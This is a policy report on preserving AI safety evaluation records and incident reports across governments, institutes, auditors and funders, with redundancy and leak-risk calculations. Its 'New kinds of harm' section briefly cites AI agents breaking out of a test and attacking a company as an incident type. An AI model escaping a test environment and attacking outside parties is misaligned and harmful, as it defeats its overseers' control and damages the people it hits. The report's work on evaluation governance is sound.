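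Few governments have incident-reporting rules to align, though the count depends on the definition used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the OECD's idea of a serious incident and records 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 places where a search found none. Only two of Britain's 44 provisions on general-purpose AI in the areas studied concern serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues looked for reporting duties specific to AI and found none outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026.

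California and New York will use nearly the same form, which helps. According to IRMI, a New York report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California asks for the same four things. But neither list includes the model's version, the number of people affected or the amount of damage, so a future office might be unable to apply a new threshold to old reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's regulator has broad rulemaking powers, so it could add these fields without new legislation.

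Voluntary databases can keep collecting incident reports when a government repeals a reporting duty or closes an office. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Both are far from complete. They favour dramatic events in English-language media over slow or widespread harm, and incidents inside a company rarely reach them unless the company discloses them.

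Voluntary databases can still give a minimum, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. They can also help bridge a gap in official figures. Suppose an office had 60 incidents on file in the last year of a reporting law, and a voluntary database had caught 15 of them. If the database records 20 comparable incidents the following year, the best estimate of the total is 80. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be half that or nearly double. The estimate also assumes that journalists haven't become more interested in AI, which is doubtful. The office should match the two lists every year, because this has to be done while the official files are still open.

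### New kinds of harm

Keeping a definition fixed preserves a trend but can exclude new kinds of incidents. A definition written in 2023 might not have covered AI agents that break out of a test and attack a company, and an office that kept using it would have consistent data that omitted such attacks. SB 53's definition already looks narrow after one summer. Sidhu and colleagues also note that other dangerous industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

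Waymo could keep its series on injuries and airbags because those outcomes were severe enough to require reporting both before and after the amendment. An AI office could likewise keep a small core of outcomes, such as deaths, injuries and confirmed break-ins, and add new categories without changing the core. The core would not be enough on its own, because the worst outcomes should be rare, and counts that stay at zero give little warning.

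Lower severity tiers could capture more incidents. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use several measures of severity, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. If AI incident reports gave the actual figures, a later office could change any threshold and reclassify the old reports. For harms that nobody has anticipated, the form needs an "other" box with room for a full description. When many incidents start to be filed there, the office should create a new category, apply it to the old descriptions, and publish figures under both the old and new categories for a year.

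## Keeping the evidence in several places

Voluntary incident databases can outlast a government's own reporting rules, and test records are also safer if several bodies hold them. Suppose three bodies each hold a full copy of an office's records, and each body has a 70% chance of still existing in five years. If their survival is independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one copy survives.

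If there is also a 20% chance of a shock that stops all three at once, such as the loss of a funder they share, the chance that at least one copy survives falls to 0.8 × 0.973, or 78%. Adding more holders exposed to the same shock couldn't raise the figure above 80%. Adding one holder that the shock can't reach would raise it from 78% to 89%, even if that holder had only a 50% chance of lasting.

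The calculation also assumes that each body holds all the evidence. If one body keeps the tasks, another the transcripts and a third the means of running the model, a team that wants to repeat the test needs all three. The chance that all three last is only 34%, even without a common shock, so a single body holding everything would be safer.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, defines institutional resilience in similar terms, as redundancy, diversity and resistance to single points of failure. If testing bodies share a dependence, it is most likely on model access, money or political support. In September 2026 the UK institute had its own budget, staff and agreements, but a single White House request to two companies interrupted its access to new models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, the AI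 minister, partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III for restoring that access, but most evaluators can't rely on diplomacy at that level.

American non-profits aren't necessarily safe from this kind of shock either. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could cut off access to models for the foreign staff of an evaluator based in California.

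### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has had the same ten members since November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

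Members have published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the reports to find out who did which parts of the work.

| Joint test | Subject | Models tested | Members that ran models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Three general benchmarks | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia |
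| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking | Unnamed in the fraud and leaks part | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

Only Britain and Singapore ran models in all three tests. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. For the 2025 test of agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, Moonshot. If Singapore's institute closed, Kenya would still have the tasks, but the reports don't show that it could run them. Adan and colleagues caution that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative.

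The United States did not take part in the test of agents. The network has ten members, but Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by October 2026, so its most recent published results are more than a year old.

The language test will be easier to repeat, because Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B are open-weight models that anyone can keep copies of. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also includes the scoring criteria and the instructions for human markers. The report on fraud and data leaks identifies the agents only as Model A and Model B, and Model A has closed weights. A later team could reuse the tasks but couldn't compare its scores with a known model's.

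*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately focuses more on how to test agents than on the results. In some existing tests, a language model simulates the tools an agent uses, so the same request can get a different reply each time. The testers wrote the simulated tools by hand instead, which made the conditions the same in every language. They also found that AI and human graders disagreed on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the grader, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A new office that read this would know to keep human graders for those languages.

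Since then the network has mainly produced guidance. It met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first best-practice guide, and it plans to focus on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute has published a paper on what to prioritise when money is short, a question the guide leaves open. The paper recommends starting with light tests and asking what decision the results could change. The network is a good place to keep methods like these, but it keeps far fewer results, and members can't use test data that nobody has shared with them.

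A consortium can have many members and still publish no records of its work. NIST's AI consortium had grown to about 280 organisations by the time NIST renamed it in May 2026. But NIST had shared no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments with the public, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

### A synthesis that anyone may copy

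The *International AI Safety Report* preserves a record of how experts interpreted the evidence at a given date. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report names China as a nominator but not the United States, so it doesn't seem to depend on US support.

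Publishing the report repeatedly makes it more useful, because readers can compare editions. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the editions continue, a reader in 2035 can see when expert opinion changed, and on what evidence, even if every testing office has closed by then. The report's open licence lets anyone copy and republish it, so it should be very hard to lose.

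However, the 2026 report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 report had covered, to concentrate on frontier risks. Anyone following those subjects will find a gap after one year. Because the report summarises existing research, it also can't preserve test results that an office never released.

The United Nations now has its own synthesis. Its Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 researchers and a mandate from all 193 member states, published a first assessment on 1 July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests linking the panel to the network of institutes so that they can agree on what to measure. That would make their figures easier to compare. The two syntheses should stay separate, though, because they have different political backers and one could continue if the other lost its support.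 They share a weakness, since both need somebody to publish the underlying studies.

### What open software can preserve

The UK institute released Inspect, a software package for running AI evaluations, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a scorer and a "solver", which contains the prompts, the tools and the steps that the model goes through. Each run produces a log of the settings, messages, tool calls and scores. A later team can apply a new scoring rule to an old log without running the model again.

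The British government can't recall the copies of Inspect that other people already have. If the institute stopped maintaining the software, someone else would have to, because developers keep changing how outside programs connect to their models. METR is capable of doing this and would have a strong reason to, since it moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect in 2026.

Inspect can run a secret test, but a copy of the software doesn't include the secret tasks. Having the software also doesn't entitle anyone to access an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards off. A volunteer who runs a good test may have no official to send the results to, and nobody has to act on them.

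Having everyone use the same package is also risky. If Inspect had a subtle scoring error, several evaluators could get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Singapore's Moonshot is worth maintaining partly for this reason, even if Inspect is better.

The bigger problem is that the network, the report and Inspect all depend on one British institute. It coordinates the network, shares the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and maintains Inspect. No statute protects it. The 2026 report gives a contact address at DSIT, the department that Burnham abolished five months later. The institute has come through that change well, but if a future government closed the institute, work on all three could stall at the same time.

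A few simple precautions would reduce this risk. Mila could be ready to run the secretariat alone, and another member could agree in advance to take over as coordinator of the network. Someone outside the British government could have the right to publish new versions of Inspect.

### Outside evaluators and the people who pay them

METR holds a suite of private tasks, records of how long people took to complete them, and transcripts of AI runs. Epoch AI holds a long series of benchmark scores. Neither has to change its tests when a president or prime minister leaves office, so both are useful partners for government testers.

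Evaluators depend on developers, especially for access to new and withdrawn models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and companies, and possible conflicts of interest.

Evaluators also need people inside the companies who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. An evaluator can lose a lot of background knowledge this way, even if its formal access stays the same.

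Whoever pays for a test may own it. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and owns the questions it commissioned. Epoch withheld the solutions to a small part of the set from OpenAI to check for unfair advantages. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the work was done. If the two organizations had a dispute, Epoch would still have its records but might not be free to give the questions to a government.

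In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, one company sometimes supplied several things. The research community Masakhane used free credits from OpenAI for a benchmark that tested OpenAI's models, and several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI. None of the access programmes behind these projects offered long-term, automatically renewing access. Such arrangements can produce good research, but they are a poor basis for a ten-year series of tests.

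Philanthropic funding avoids the conflict of interest that comes with taking developers' money, but it can leave several organisations dependent on the same donor. Epoch AI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research have all had grants from Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. If it turned to other causes, three apparently separate holders of evidence could shrink at the same time. Evaluators could protect their data by naming in writing a successor to take it over, preferably one with a different main donor.

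### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that made outside evaluation a White House policy but created no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four commitments: each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

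In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, CNA (2026) reports. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore sign a contract by the December deadline and then produce no evidence for a long time.

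The evidence may not be what a future testing office needs. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls intended to do very little. The December statement describes a broader job, monitoring "model safety", which might include testing the model itself. Outsiders can't tell which job the auditors have until the contracts are public.

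The six sets of records could also be hard to compare. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify one testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the fair question of who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

None of the four commitments covers who owns the records or how long anyone must keep them, so both depend on each company's contract with its auditor. Consultancy contracts often give the finished work to the client and make the consultant return or destroy confidential material at the end. If the AI contracts follow that pattern, the developer could end up with the only complete file. In financial auditing, by contrast, American rules make the auditors of public companies keep their working papers for seven years,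 so there is a second copy outside the company.

If the accord lapses, a company could let its auditor's contract run out and not replace the auditor. Records already with the board committee would stay in the company, which could keep them private. The EU's code of practice might preserve some of them, since signatories promise to keep their safety documentation for ten years. But Meta didn't sign the code, and an auditor's raw logs may not count as the developer's documentation.

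A few lines in each contract would prevent most of this. The contract should require the auditor to keep its own copy of its tests, logs and reports for at least ten years, even if the contract or the accord ends. It should also name another holder in case the auditor closes, and allow the auditor to tell government testers that a file exists. December 2026 is the easiest time to ask for these terms, because the companies are still hiring auditors.

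### Research centres as assessors

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would add an assessor to the government's classified hacking tests. Liu names four candidates, all of them federally funded research and development centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
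- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

A private non-profit or university runs each centre, under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor.

Federal officials keep the final decision under this arrangement. Liu compares it to FedRAMP, through which federal agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. A separate part of the proposal would have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models before release.

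The centres are well placed to keep evidence. Lincoln Laboratory dates from 1951 and the Software Engineering Institute from 1984, so both have outlasted many administrations. Their agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them from relying on developers' money.

They are less independent of the government. The four centres have different managers, but the Pentagon or its agencies sponsor all of them, so a hostile defence secretary could stop all four. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be an awkward choice for checking the NSA's work. Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk in 2026, might also doubt that an assessor funded by the Pentagon would treat it fairly.

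### The evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, deals with private auditors. They point out that AI developers now either test their own models or choose who does. By contrast, independent bodies crash-test cars, and auditors of public companies answer to an independent board under government oversight.

The Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would be a federal body that accredits auditing firms, funds them with the fees developers pay to opt in, and assigns a firm to each audit. An auditor with an unwelcome finding would then have less reason to fear losing its next job.

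Assignment could make records harder to compare if each new auditor brought its own tests. The clearinghouse could prevent this by accrediting only firms that use a common record format, and by requiring every firm to deposit a copy of its file. It would then have a series of records covering all the participating developers, and would keep it even if a firm closed.

| | Research centres | Clearinghouse |
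| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | Federal contracts | Fees from developers that opt in |
| Independence from developers | Strong, because they take no developer money | Fairly strong while developers can't choose their auditor |
| Independence from government | Weak, with one main sponsor | Private auditors under federal oversight |
| Access to secrets | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Company secrets by contract, classified tests only with clearances |
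| Main political risk | The Pentagon ends or redirects the work | A new administration replaces the leaders, or developers stop paying |
| Likely home of the records | The centre and its sponsor | Each auditor, plus the clearinghouse if it requires copies |

Fees wouldn't protect the clearinghouse from politics. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors, gets its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. The House of Representatives still voted in 2025 to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the provision failed in the Senate. The AI clearinghouse would be more vulnerable, because its fees would be voluntary and the president could probably dismiss its leaders.

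Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a fund for assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set the eligibility rules, and assessors would need, among other things, a record of testing and good internal security. Because the non-profit would be outside government, a president couldn't replace its director, but the non-profit would have no power over a developer that refused to take part.

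Of the two federal designs, research centres are better for secret hacking tests, and the clearinghouse is better for regular audits of company safeguards. Having both would be safer than having two of either, because their funding comes from different sources. A single hostile administration could still damage both, so at least one full set of the shareable records should be kept outside the United States.

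### Cost, leaks and conflicting results

Several bodies may spend scarce money and testers' time on the same work, but how much they spend depends on what they duplicate. A range like Zero Energy takes months to build but is cheap to run, so one institute can build it and two others can run it.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking a secret test over five years, keeping three full copies raises the chance of at least one leak to 14%. That risk hardly matters for scores and known faults, but it may be too high for a working attack on a power grid.

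Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Each holder stores an encrypted copy of the archive, and software splits the key into pieces so that unlocking the archive requires any two of them. The table assumes that the holders' failures and leaks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the archive stays usable | Chance of a damaging leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 70% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 97% | 14% |
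| Three holders, any two can unlock | 78% | 0.7% |
| Five holders, any two can unlock | 97% | 2.3% |

Five holders with a split key do better than a single holder on both counts. The method suits retired tests and old transcripts, but it is less useful for a test that an office runs every week, because the staff would have to keep an unlocked copy. A common shock also removes much of the benefit, as it does with ordinary copies.

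When several holders of evidence run their own tests on a model, their results will sometimes differ. A developer could then advertise the lower danger score, and a minister could pick whichever score suits the government. Agencies that rely on several testers should decide beforehand whose result counts for a given decision, or what happens if two results fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

Disagreement is also useful, because an office working alone may never discover its own mistakes. In the network's language test, Japan and Australia ran their own tests alongside Singapore's, which made such mistakes easier to find. Testing bodies could do something similar by all running the same test on one open-weight model every year. Since the model would be identical everywhere, any difference in results larger than chance would have to come from their methods. They could then correct for that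 difference when comparing results on models that only one of them could test.
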